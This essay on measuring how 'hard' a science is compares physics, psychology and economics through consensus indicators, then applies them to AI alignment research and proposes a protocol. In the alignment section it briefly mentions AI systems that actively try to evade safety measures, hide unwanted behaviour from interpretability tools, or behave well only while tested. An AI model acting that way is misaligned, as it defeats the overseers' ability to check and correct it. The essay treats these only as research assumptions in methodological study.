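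### Is agreement on benchmarks consensus?

Machine learning researchers often compare programs on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Two groups that test the same program on the same benchmark should get almost the same score, even if they reject each other's theories. Benchmarking fits the definition of hardness unusually well, because researchers can use data to settle which program did better.

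Researchers can accept that one program scored 91% on a benchmark and another 89%, and still disagree about whether the benchmark measures anything useful. Agreement on benchmark scores is therefore closer to economists' agreement on method than to agreement on findings.

Consensus can also be short-lived. Nguyen and Eger note that measures from the early 2000s dominated the scoring of computer-generated text until the late 2010s, when much better ones quickly replaced them. An analyst who counted how many papers used the same measure in 2015 would have found strong consensus on a method that the field was about to abandon. But the quick change suggests that researchers gave up a familiar method when a better one appeared, as one would hope in a hard science. Tracking how long such changes take would be more informative than counting how many papers share a benchmark in a given year, because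 that number may be high only because no other benchmark exists.

Benchmarks should also raise the share of positive results. A paper that proposes a new method usually needs to show that it beats an old one, and researchers can keep adjusting the new method until it does. Suppose a researcher tries ten variants that are all exactly as good as the old method, and each score includes some luck. One of the variants will get the best of the eleven scores 10 times out of 11, so 91% of such projects will appear to find an improvement even though none of the variants is better. Fanelli found the same rate of positive results in psychology. If the researcher also ran ten versions of the old method, the rate would fall to 50%. Most of the successes in the machine learning papers on fluid equations also came from weak comparisons.

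Fanelli's search would miss most of this work, since papers that propose a method seldom say that they "test the hypothesis". Conference rules could also change the share of positive results. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that NeurIPS now asks authors to choose a type of contribution, and that the new system formally makes room for negative results. If authors respond by publishing more of them, that share will fall without any change in how objective the authors are.

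### Which indicators are still usable?

Some indicators probably cannot be corrected for this field. Page limits fix the length of papers, and rejection rates depend on newcomers and withdrawals. Agreement about venues, on which Van Buskirk and colleagues ranked computer science last, partly reflects the number of specialisms in the field. The table gives corrections for the other indicators.

| Indicator | Correction |
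|---|---|
| Reviewer agreement | Compare conferences with similar acceptance rates, reviews per paper and workloads |
| Price's index | Subtract the growth of the literature that authors actually cite, use one date per paper, and compare conferences only with conferences |
| Citation concentration | Merge versions of the same paper, leave out tools, datasets and models, and compare papers of the same age |
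| Shared references | Make the same exclusions and use papers from the same month |
| Share of positive results | Count only papers whose authors tuned the old method as carefully as the new one |
| Wording | Use only papers from before November 2022 |

Reviewer agreement is the most usable of the six measures, because organisers can test it under controlled conditions by sending the same papers to two committees. Price's index is the easiest to calculate but the least useful, because correcting for the field's growth removes most of the signal.

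## Do the measures track a field's maturity or its subject's complexity?

Growth in a field's literature can change its Price's index within a few years, as it did in language processing. Other differences between fields have lasted much longer, and people usually attribute them to age or complexity. Comparing physics, biology and sociology cannot separate the two explanations, because Comte's hierarchy puts these fields in the same order by age and by complexity.

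### What each explanation predicts

On the maturity view, a field becomes a harder science as it ages, so its scores should start low and rise. Evans and colleagues quote Kuhn's remark that acquiring a paradigm is "a sign of maturity". Kuhn's version predicts a jump when rival schools give way to a paradigm, and perhaps a dip when scientists begin to doubt that paradigm. We can test these predictions only if we measure maturity separately from consensus. If we call sociology immature because sociologists disagree, its immaturity can't explain their disagreement. An analyst could instead count a field's age from, say, its first specialised journal.

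On the complexity view, a field's scores depend on what it studies, so scores should differ between fields from the start and remain stable. Subfields of one discipline should also differ according to their subjects. Fanelli and Glänzel call complexity the best explanation they have, but say the causes of their results are "far from understood". They add that larger systems are not always more complex to describe. The pressure of a gas, for example, follows a short law, although nobody could track its molecules one by one. They therefore expect some soft fields within physics and some high-consensus fields within the social sciences.

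Sanbonmatsu and colleagues explain how complexity could affect the share of positive results. If a chemist claims that a compound always melts at 80 degrees, one pure sample that melts at 90 refutes the claim. If a psychologist claims that praise sometimes makes children work harder, one study that finds the effect supports the claim, while one that finds no effect does little to weaken it. Researchers who study complex subjects therefore have good reason to look for confirmations, and their null results are less informative and so harder to publish. People's behaviour also shifts with laws, customs and technology, and sometimes because they have read the research.

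In 1994, the sociologist Randall Collins offered a third explanation, tracing natural scientists' agreement to their equipment. Kuhn held that consensus makes rapid discovery possible. According to Evans and colleagues, Collins thought that rapid discovery also produces consensus. If so, a field could be old and study something simple but still be soft because it has no instruments that keep revealing new phenomena.

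The table shows what should happen to a field's scores if only one explanation is correct.

| Change | Maturity | Complexity | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field ages but keeps the same subject and equipment | Scores rise | No change | No change |
| Its researchers turn to a simpler subject | No change | Scores rise | No change |
| It acquires a new kind of instrument | No change | No change | Discovery speeds up, then consensus rises |
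| A new field opens on a simple subject | Starts soft | Starts hard | Depends on its equipment |

### Do fields harden as they age?

Fanelli and Glänzel's composite test can't separate maturity from complexity, because all its papers appeared at the start of 2012. Longer time series conflict. The fall in Price's index and the rise in positive results suggest that science became softer, while the growth of economists' teams and their increasing agreement in polls suggest that economics became harder. Each of these trends has a plausible cause other than maturity, such as slower growth of the literature or stronger pressure to publish.

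The social sciences have not obviously become more unified with age. Smelser (2001), in *Social sciences as learning systems*, writes that social scientists once hoped to find general principles, but that ever-increasing specialisation has fragmented their knowledge. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance*, which compares physicists with psychologists, describes psychology as still divided into schools and still debating its subject matter. Psychologists have run laboratories since the late nineteenth century, so the field has had time to settle such questions.

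This is evidence against a steady rise with age, but not decisive evidence. Physicists specialise too, and two specialists who never cite each other may still agree on what the textbooks teach. A supporter of the maturity view can also say that psychology needs another century. Without a date by which a field should have matured, no amount of disagreement would be evidence against the view.

### Comparisons within biology and psychology

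Molecular biology and biochemistry score as harder than botany and zoology on most of Fanelli and Glänzel's indicators, although molecular biology dates from the mid-twentieth century and botany and zoology are centuries old. This is the opposite of what we would expect if age made fields harder. The result fits the complexity view, since a protein has fewer interacting parts than a forest, but it also fits Collins's view, since molecular biologists have acquired many new techniques. By Fanelli's counts of positive results, however, molecular biology looks softer than ecology. One could also argue that molecular biologists inherited a paradigm from chemistry, in which case their field is older than it looks.

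The sociologist David Peterson watched molecular biologists and psychologists at work and compared them in *All That Is Solid* (2015). He found that the biologists engaged in "bench-building". In a review of Peterson's later book *The Unbuilt Bench*, Hollin (2026) explains that biologists buy a new piece of technology, learn to use it, and discover things that become the basis for the next discovery. Psychologists did little of this. Some had formed a journal club to make their research more rigorous, but its members published fewer and more modest studies, and Peterson doubts that stricter rules can replace new techniques.

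These observations support Collins, although Peterson treats molecular biology as typical of experimental natural science, and other natural sciences may differ. Peterson's reasons for the psychologists' difficulty also suggest that complexity matters. For ethical reasons, researchers may not do to infants what they do to cells. Social psychologists who study power also need a concept that covers both nations and children in a playground, and no instrument measures that. Complexity might therefore keep a field soft by making useful instruments hard to build.

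Comparing research on animals and people within psychology rules out the discipline's age as an explanation for any difference. Fanelli cites evidence that psychology journals about animal behaviour give more space to graphs than those about human behaviour. He also found that studies of human behaviour report more positive results than studies of animal behaviour. In biological studies that did not involve behaviour, the odds of a positive result were about the same for humans and other species (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.54). So the gap in positive results has something to do with human behaviour in particular. Its complexity could be the cause, but so could participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants, or researchers' greater control over animals.

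Psychologists once relied much more on experimental control. According to Peterson (2016), psychology in the early twentieth century was largely the study of the standardised white rat, which was cheap, plentiful and easy to manipulate. Psychologists turned more to human subjects as the limits of comparing rodents with people became clear. If psychology's scores fell during this change, the field became softer as it aged, as the complexity view would predict and the maturity view would not. Researchers could check this using the graphs and reference lists in old journals.

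Replication rates also vary within psychology. In a large project that Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Social psychology studies replicated less often than cognitive psychology studies. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues attribute this mainly to complexity, because an effect that varies with place and time will not appear in every study. But complexity alone should lead replications to find stronger effects about as often as weaker ones, and in a later project 75% found weaker effects. They accept that publication bias inflated the original estimates. They also mention that cognitive psychologists tend to test each participant many times, which makes their results more reliable regardless of the subject's complexity.

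### Are physicists' results more consistent?

All three explanations assume that physics and psychology differ in a way that needs explaining. In *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (1987), Hedges tested whether they differ in how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree.

He used the Birge ratio, which compares the spread of results with the spread expected from their stated errors. An analyst divides each result's distance from the weighted average by that result's standard error and squares the answer. The ratio is the sum of these squares divided by one less than the number of results. Suppose three teams measure a glacier's thickness as 100, 102 and 104 metres, each with a standard error of 1 metre. The squares are 4, 0 and 4, so the ratio is 8 / 2 = 4. If chance alone made the results differ, it would be about 1.

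Hedges calculated the ratio for 13 sets of measurements of the mass or lifetime of subatomic particles, and for 13 reviews of psychological and educational research on subjects such as sex differences in verbal ability and the effects of school desegregation. He then repeated the calculation after removing some results. For physics, he used the selection made by the Particle Data Group, an international team that reviews such measurements, and for psychology he removed outliers himself.

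| | Particle physics | Psychology and education |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of studies per review | 13.9 | 32.1 |
| Average Birge ratio, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Share of studies removed | 34% | 4% |
| Average Birge ratio after removal | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement after removal | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

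For psychology, Hedges reports six and none in his text, but the p-values he lists give seven and one. In both physics and psychology, studies disagreed about twice as much as chance would produce, and physicists had to discard a much larger share of their studies than psychologists did to reach similar consistency.

One weakness of the comparison is that the ratio doesn't measure how large the disagreements are. If the three teams had measured the glacier as 100, 120 and 140 metres with a standard error of 10, the ratio would still be 4. Physicists' standard errors are usually far smaller relative to what they measure, so their disagreements may be trivial in absolute terms. Hedges accepts this but points out that most psychological scales have no true zero, which makes relative precision hard to compare. He also gives examples of large errors in physical science, such as a 1961 handbook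 in which 25 of 64 values for how well elements conduct heat later proved to be wrong by more than 10%.

Hedges also selected the psychology reviews partly because they used rigorous methods, and he did not claim they were typical. In six of them, the analysis allowed results to vary with factors such as participants' age, which reduces the ratio. Any unpublished null results in psychology would have made the literature look more consistent than the research was. With 13 reviews per field, the true averages could easily differ by 1 in either direction. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues call the comparison "provocative but limited", which seems fair.

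Physicists' consensus does not seem to come simply from getting the same answer every time. Hedges argues that confidence in a theory has a stabilising effect. When measurements of a particle's lifetime disagree, physicists usually look for a fault in an experiment before they question the theory. Psychologists often have no theory strong enough to have this effect. Hedges's argument fits Kuhn's account, in which a paradigm lets researchers treat an awkward result as a puzzle, but it doesn't show whether psychologists lack such a theory because their field is young or because no simple theory would be true.

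### Habit, money and premature agreement

Publishing habits and money could produce some of the differences between fields, regardless of age or complexity. Hedges noted in 1987 that a single particle physics experiment could cost $1 million and a new accelerator centre billions. Researchers who need such equipment have to share it and agree on what to build, so their papers will have many authors. If a government paid for a survey that followed a million people for thirty years, sociologists would write papers with many authors too, though they might still disagree about what the survey showed.

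Researchers can also agree too early, or because of pressure to conform. Fanelli and Glänzel acknowledge that critics could attribute a field's consensus to social pressures that keep researchers loyal to a paradigm despite contrary evidence. Kuhn thought that training in a mature science teaches conformity, and that a paradigm can cut researchers off from important problems they cannot state in its terms.

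Researchers in hard fields can also agree on claims that turn out to be wrong. Fanelli cites an analysis of molecular biology papers in which earlier published statements, true or not, heavily influenced how researchers interpreted their experiments. Hedges describes how the accepted values of physical constants such as the charge of the electron changed significantly between 1929 and 1965. Psychologists' reliance on the white rat may be an example from a softer field. An analyst who measured psychology during that period might have recorded strong agreement on method, shortly before researchers began to doubt that studying rats could tell them enough about people.

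Most indicators would make a field with premature consensus look like a hard science, because researchers who agree for bad reasons still cite the same papers, write short introductions and give each other good reviews.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest test of the maturity view would compare fields at the same age instead of on the same date. An analyst could calculate the same indicators for the first fifty years of molecular biology, experimental psychology and sociology, correcting for growth. The three curves should start low and rise together if maturity matters most, but differ from the beginning if complexity does. Publishing habits changed between these periods, so the analyst would also need to compare each young field with an established one, such as chemistry, in the same years.

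Testing the complexity view requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on a field's name. Fanelli and Glänzel suggest ranking subjects directly, if possible. Judges could read descriptions of research problems that don't name the discipline, and estimate how many interacting causes a researcher would have to control. If complexity drives the scores, the judges' ratings should predict them within a discipline as well as between disciplines.

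Across the eight disciplines that Evans and colleagues studied, differences in vocabulary turnover accounted for 69% of the variation in consensus scores. Kuhn and Collins would both expect this correlation, but they disagree about what starts the process. If Collins is right, turnover should rise soon after a subfield adopts an instrument, and consensus should rise later. Analysts could test this with an instrument that different subfields adopted in different years. Evans and colleagues also suggest that a change of paradigm might appear in such data as a vocabulary that is concentrated both before and after the change, but on different words.

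None of these tests would distinguish sound consensus from premature consensus. To do that, researchers would have to track widely accepted findings and record how many later replicated, and how long colleagues took to find the errors in the rest. In two fraud cases that Fanelli and Glänzel describe, colleagues noticed the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön's duplicated graphs in less than a year, while the social psychologist Diederik Stapel went unchallenged for 20 years. Two cases prove very little, but a large sample of ordinary errors from each field would show whether its researchers agree because they have checked the findings.

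## Where would the measures place AI alignment research?

The three explanations of hardness make different predictions about AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. The maturity view predicts that the field will look soft while it is young and then harden. On the complexity view it may stay soft, because a large language model has billions of interacting parts. If Collins is right to emphasize instruments, the field may reach consensus sooner, because researchers with access to a model can record and alter every number inside it, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Hardly anyone has applied the measures to the field, though its researchers have long argued about where it stands.

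### What people mean by "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, explains in its note *Pre-paradigmatic* that this means researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods for making progress. Dovetail adds that they largely agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm. The social scientists who puzzled Kuhn disagreed about problems as well as methods, so on this account alignment researchers are less divided.

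The differences over method can be large. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field into research agendas and lists the assumptions behind each. People who work on "iterative alignment", correcting a model's behaviour through further training, assume among other things that a model will find it hard to deceive them without practice. People who work on "control" assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to get round safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. The two groups need not be rival schools, because a researcher can work on control as insurance without expecting AI systems to be hostile.

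In a 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey disputes that label for mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Sharkey argues that its researchers inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. They took over the idea that networks represent things in patterns spread across many neurons, along with methods such as finding the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly or disabling part of a network to see what changes.

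Sharkey divides the work within this paradigm into two waves. The first ran into trouble when researchers found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the second, from about 2022, they used sparse dictionary learning to split a network's activity into more meaningful parts, or "features". Sharkey thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025. Features kept splitting into smaller ones when researchers used larger dictionaries, and nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature.

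In the comments on the post, one reader objected that disabling a part to see what changes is weak evidence that interpretability descends from neuroscience, because it is the most basic experiment in any science. Another suspected that people who call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that it has no *good* paradigm. Sharkey replied that the question is subjective, since someone who sees interpretability as a branch of neuroscience will find a paradigm, while someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning may not.

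The dispute is partly about words, but the two positions imply different citation patterns. If interpretability had a paradigm that is now in crisis, researchers who disagree today should still cite the same works from before the crisis. If it never had one, they should cite few of the same works from any period.

Sharkey's account also contains a small piece of evidence for hardness. He says one publication in particular brought on the crisis. It appears to be a progress update, listed by Arb Research among Google DeepMind's outputs, in which the company's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse dictionary methods on practical tasks and said it would give them lower priority. Researchers who drop a popular method because it failed a test are letting data settle a question, whether or not they have a paradigm. But Sharkey acknowledges that the second wave still has firm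 supporters and still makes progress.

### Which papers belong to the field?

Before calculating any indicator, an analyst has to decide which papers are about alignment. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva wanted to find out whether safety research deals with racism, which it hardly does, but the classification also identified 2,182 papers on AI safety, defined narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

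Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched more broadly in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, looked for 114 safety keywords and 102 keywords from AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination, and used a language model to filter the matches. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Silva compared the two classifications and found that they agreed closely on ethics but not on safety, because Roytburg and Miller's safety category also includes general work on robustness and on explaining models' outputs.

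Even a fixed definition leaves doubtful cases. Silva gave two language models the same instructions for judging whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, and they agreed on 85% of the screened papers. Kappa was only 0.46, because most papers met this criterion. One of the study's authors then judged the disagreements and sided with the main model in 73% of them. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any shared mistakes went unnoticed.

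Neither count includes preprints, forum posts or company reports. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not passed peer review and many reappear later as conference papers. This is reasonable for a study of conferences, but it removes much of what alignment researchers read. Arb Research went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum (a website where researchers publish and discuss informal work) and a year of Twitter, and organized about 800 links. It notes that OpenAI's system cards, the 60-page reports that accompany new models, contain a large part of the company's public safety work. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and say that they mostly captured work that is already clear enough to write a paper about.

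The choice of source affects what the field appears to study. In Silva's corpus, 72% of safety papers are about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 37 are about agent foundations, which Dovetail works on. Two are about control, although Arb Research lists Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on it. Silva gave each paper a single main topic, so some work on control may be counted under other topics, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

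A conference corpus may also make the field look more uniform than it is. Silva found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. This could reflect agreement on method among safety researchers, or it could reflect which papers conferences accept. Machine learning conferences favour work with measurable results, so researchers whose ideas don't suit a benchmark may post them on a forum instead. An analyst could add forum posts to the corpus, but few of the usual indicators would work on them, because posts often have links instead of reference lists and most get no formal review.

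### How much growth would distort the figures

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports that publications on AI safety have increased since 2016 and suggests that the spread of deep learning may be part of the reason. In Silva's corpus, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The count grew at a rate *g* of 0.73, doubling roughly every year. Some of the growth may come from Silva's definition, because few highly capable systems existed to study in 2020.

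Price's index would be almost useless for such a field. With *g* at 0.73, growth alone would put 97% of references within the last five years if authors cited only other safety papers, which they don't. Over the same period, the total number of papers at the ten conferences grew from 6,946 to 20,160, a growth rate of 0.21, which alone would give an index of 66%. The index for an alignment researcher who cites both literatures would probably fall between the two figures. Either figure would put alignment level with or above Price's physics and biochemistry journals, even if its researchers agreed about nothing.

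The growth also makes omissions of recent papers matter more. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 59% are from 2025. Roytburg and Miller's corpus also runs to 2025, but it lacks that year's NeurIPS and ICML papers because the conferences' archives did not yet include them. Those two conferences published 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva's data.

### What researchers have counted so far

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. Among authors with at least two papers in their corpus, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving safety authors and 68.2% for those involving ethics authors. These percentages are consistent with each other if there are only two groups, with about 47% of collaborations within safety, 36% within ethics and 17% between them. If authors had paired up at random, only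 about half of collaborations would have been within one group, so chance doesn't explain the divide.

However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in this analysis had a mixed record. Since the percentages allow for only two groups, Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to a side. Either choice would hide some of the contact between the two communities. The sides are also defined by keywords, so two authors who study the same problem using different terms will look further apart than they are.

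Roytburg and Miller call the links between the safety and ethics communities fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the co-author network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

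Co-authorship is also poor evidence about paradigms. Astronomers rarely write papers with semiconductor researchers, but this is not taken as a sign that physics lacks a paradigm. Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between safety research and a neighbouring field. Whether alignment consists of rival schools depends on divisions within safety research, which they did not measure.

In a pilot study of how alignment researchers support their claims, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers for five practices. Nine discussed the limits of their findings in more than a token way, and four tested the worst case or an adversary's best attempt. One met the standard for disclosing its materials, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central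 claim.

Navaie found no cases of independent verification in ten papers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for how often it occurs. He reasonably concludes that the practice cannot be common, though the interval still allows for it in more than a quarter of papers. He was also the only coder, so nobody knows whether another reader would have scored the papers the same way. He is now working on a sample of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

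Other teams can usually replicate a finding only after it is published, so a paper will seldom cite a replication of its own central claim. A larger sample won't solve this problem, and papers in physics or psychology might also score close to zero. It would be better to take papers two or three years old and count how many other teams have since tried to replicate their central claims.

Navaie argues more broadly that most machine learning researchers show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers often need to show that it won't do something under any conditions. In one way, this makes their claims more like those of a hard science. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a model never gives out dangerous instructions, just as a contrary measurement refutes a chemist's claim about a melting point. But no number of failed attacks proves the claim about the model,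 and Navaie points out that a model might behave well only because it is being tested. Data can therefore settle questions about weaknesses much more easily than questions about safety.

### What researchers say about priorities

Dovetail's claim that people agree on the problems is easier to check, because researchers have answered surveys about them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score.

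The highest score, 21.25, went to research on how abilities emerge as models grow, but only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third place. The other areas in the top five had between three and nine ratings each. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional, although they also cite "strong expert consensus" as a reason to fund some of the areas.

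The survey's design makes consensus hard to detect. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so specialists mostly rated their own areas. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but this could be true even if each of them had chosen a different area.

In 2026, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that tries to build compassion into AI systems, asked people about disputed questions instead. A panel of 14 researchers rated 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good efficiently, then cast 1,444 votes on those statements and one more.

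The answers varied widely. Forum votes on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering had a standard deviation of 3.1, close to the 3.2 that answers spread evenly over the whole scale would give. That is about as much disagreement as a poll can show without splitting into two extreme camps. The panel's answers on whether it is now more important to work on preventing vast suffering than on preventing extinction had a standard deviation of 3.2. Voters agreed most on whether compassion should be among the values that alignment promotes, with 89% in favour and a standard deviation of 1.9.

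Forum voters and the panel also disagreed with each other. Of the voters, 84% thought that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel's average was only +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and with answers that varied this much, a panel of 14 is too small to show which way experts lean.

CaML warns that its panel probably cares more about animals and extreme suffering than alignment researchers generally do, and several members work for animal advocacy groups. The forum's readers were self-selected. CaML also deliberately chose controversial statements, so the polls can't show how much alignment researchers agree about ordinary ones. Some of the disagreement was over the meaning of "neglected". People who thought non-human suffering was neglected tended to compare the attention it gets with the moral stakes, while others compared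 it with ordinary opinion. Wallace complained of the same problem in sociology.

### The comparison with physics, psychology and economics

The table compares the available data on alignment with figures for three established fields. The self-ratings come from Braught and colleagues, the figures on venues from Van Buskirk and colleagues, the rejection rates from Zuckerman and Merton, the figures on reviewers from Cicchetti, those on references from Zhang and Glänzel, and those on positive results from Fanelli. The row on shared references summarises Fanelli and Glänzel's findings. The economists' opinions come from the 2020 poll, and the psychology replications are those described by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues. Some categories are broader or narrower than the column headings suggest. Cicchetti's physics is solid-state physics, Zhang and Glänzel group economics with political science, and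 Fanelli groups it with business. A dash means that these studies give no separate or comparable figure.

| Indicator | Physics | Psychology | Economics | Alignment | Likely distortion in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus as members rate it, 0–10 | 8.42 | 7.49 | 7.42 | None found | People used to calling their field pre-paradigmatic may score it low |
| Named the most popular top venue | 31.5% | 8.6% | 41.9% | None found | Work is spread over conferences, forums and company websites |
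| Journals' rejection rate, 1967 | 24% | 70% | 69% | None found | Alignment papers compete with all of machine learning |
| Agreement between reviewers, 0–1 | 0.32 | – | 0.37 | None found | Reviewers may share the author's agenda |
| Price's index, 2014 | 34.7% | – | 24.6% | None found | Growth alone could give 66–97% |
| Ageing of papers per year, after allowing for growth | 5.1% | – | 3.4% | None found | The result depends on which literature's growth the analyst subtracts |
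| Odds ratio for positive results, against space science | 2.35 | 4.94 | 5.07 | None found | Successful attacks and successful defences both count as positive |
| Shared references | Several with each of a few papers | Least coherent | More coherent than psychology | None found | Papers cite the same models and tools |
| Agreement with statements about the field | – | – | Strong consensus on 15 of 46 | Standard deviations up to 3.2 on an 11-point scale | Voters chose to take part, and the statements were controversial |
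| Independent checks of findings | – | 36% of replications significant | – | Cited in 0 of 10 papers | Checks usually appear after the paper |
| Collaborations within one of two camps | – | – | – | 83% | Keywords define the camps, and the divide is with AI ethics |

Alignment has figures only in the last three rows of the table, where the other fields have either no figure or one that measures something different. The published numbers therefore cannot be used to place alignment in the hierarchy. People who call it softer than psychology, or as hard as the rest of machine learning, are relying on impressions.

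### A protocol

An analyst could fill most of the gaps with public data. The analyst should first publish the rules for choosing papers, before collecting any. It would be sensible to use both Silva's narrow definition and the broad one from Roytburg and Miller, who have released code and data for it. Each definition should be applied separately to conference papers, to preprints, and to forum posts and company reports. Each work should count once, dated by its first public appearance. A person should also label a random sample of papers, including ones on which the language models agree.

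Comparing alignment with physics would mix any difference in consensus with differences in growth, age and publishing habits. The comparison therefore needs control subfields from the same conferences and years whose output grew at a similar rate. Some candidates appear in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences. Safety and robustness had the steepest growth, but papers on reasoning and on long-context modelling (handling very long texts) also grew exponentially, and each topic passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Preference alignment grew as fast but overlaps with alignment, so it can't serve as a control.

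The five subfields that Li and colleagues compared are too broad to help place alignment research. They sorted papers by conference, which would not separate out safety research, because 97% of Silva's safety papers appeared at general machine learning and language processing conferences. Their subfields would still show how much the indicators normally vary within AI. In their data, for instance, research on the web and information retrieval had the strongest ties to industry, and machine learning had the most concentrated international collaboration.

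To measure the age of references without the growth formula, the analyst can divide the number of references to each year's papers by the number of papers published that year. Silva found 160 safety papers from 2023 and 580 from 2024. If safety papers from 2025 made 320 references to the first group and 1,160 to the second, 78% of these references would go to the newer papers. But papers from both years would average two references each, so interest in the older papers would not have faded. The analyst should do the same for references to other machine learning papers, and repeat both calculations for the controls.

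To study shared references, the analyst should sort alignment papers by agenda, such as interpretability, red-teaming and the oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors, and remove models, datasets, software and benchmarks from the reference lists. The analyst should then count the references shared by pairs of papers published within a few months of each other, and compare pairs from the same agenda with pairs from different ones. Papers on the same topic share more references in any field, so the test is whether the drop between agendas is bigger than the drop between topics in the control subfields. As Hargens did, the analyst should also read a sample of the citing passages to see how authors use the works that several agendas share.

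The coding rule for positive results should suit the field. Silva found that 21% of safety papers design attacks, and a successful attack is a positive result for the researchers even though it exposes a weakness in the model. Coders should record what the researchers set out to show, whether they succeeded, and whether the claim was about a weakness or a protection. Two people who don't know the prediction should code each paper. They would need about 320 papers from each subfield to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Fanelli found between the rates of positive results in physics (85%) and psychology (92%). They should also follow a few methods, starting with sparse dictionary learning, to see whether researchers use them less after a published failure.

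Repeated reviews would take the most work. The organisers would recruit four reviewers for each of 200 alignment papers and 200 control papers, two who work on the paper's agenda or topic and two who do not, for a total of 1,600 reviews. If agreement is about as high as it was for the NSF's physics proposals, each subfield's figure would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to detect a difference of about 0.15. An easier first attempt could use the public scores of papers submitted to ICLR, although the conference does not choose reviewers by agenda.

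| Measurement | Would count for a shared paradigm | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of references, after allowing for growth | Interest in old papers fades at least as fast as in the controls | Authors keep going back to old works to argue about foundations |
| Shared references | Agendas overlap as much as topics within a control subfield do | Papers share many references within an agenda and few between agendas |
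| Positive results | Researchers report failures as often as in the controls, and drop methods that fail | Failures are rarer, and methods survive them |
| Repeated reviews | Reviewers from inside and outside an agenda favour the same papers | Each group favours its own agenda's work |
| Choice of corpus | The pattern is the same in papers, preprints and posts | Conference papers look united and forum posts do not |

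Shared references and repeated reviews should be given the most weight because they compare the agendas directly. The age of references should be given the least, since an old reference can indicate either a settled result or an open dispute.

Some combinations of results would be more informative than any single measure. If agendas share references from before 2025 but few later ones, and reviewers have begun to disagree, that would fit Sharkey's description of a paradigm in crisis. If agendas share few references from any period, the usual label of "pre-paradigmatic" is probably right. If alignment matches the control subfields on every measure, it would be no more pre-paradigmatic than research on long-context modelling, and anyone who kept the label would have to explain why it doesn't apply to the rest of machine learning.
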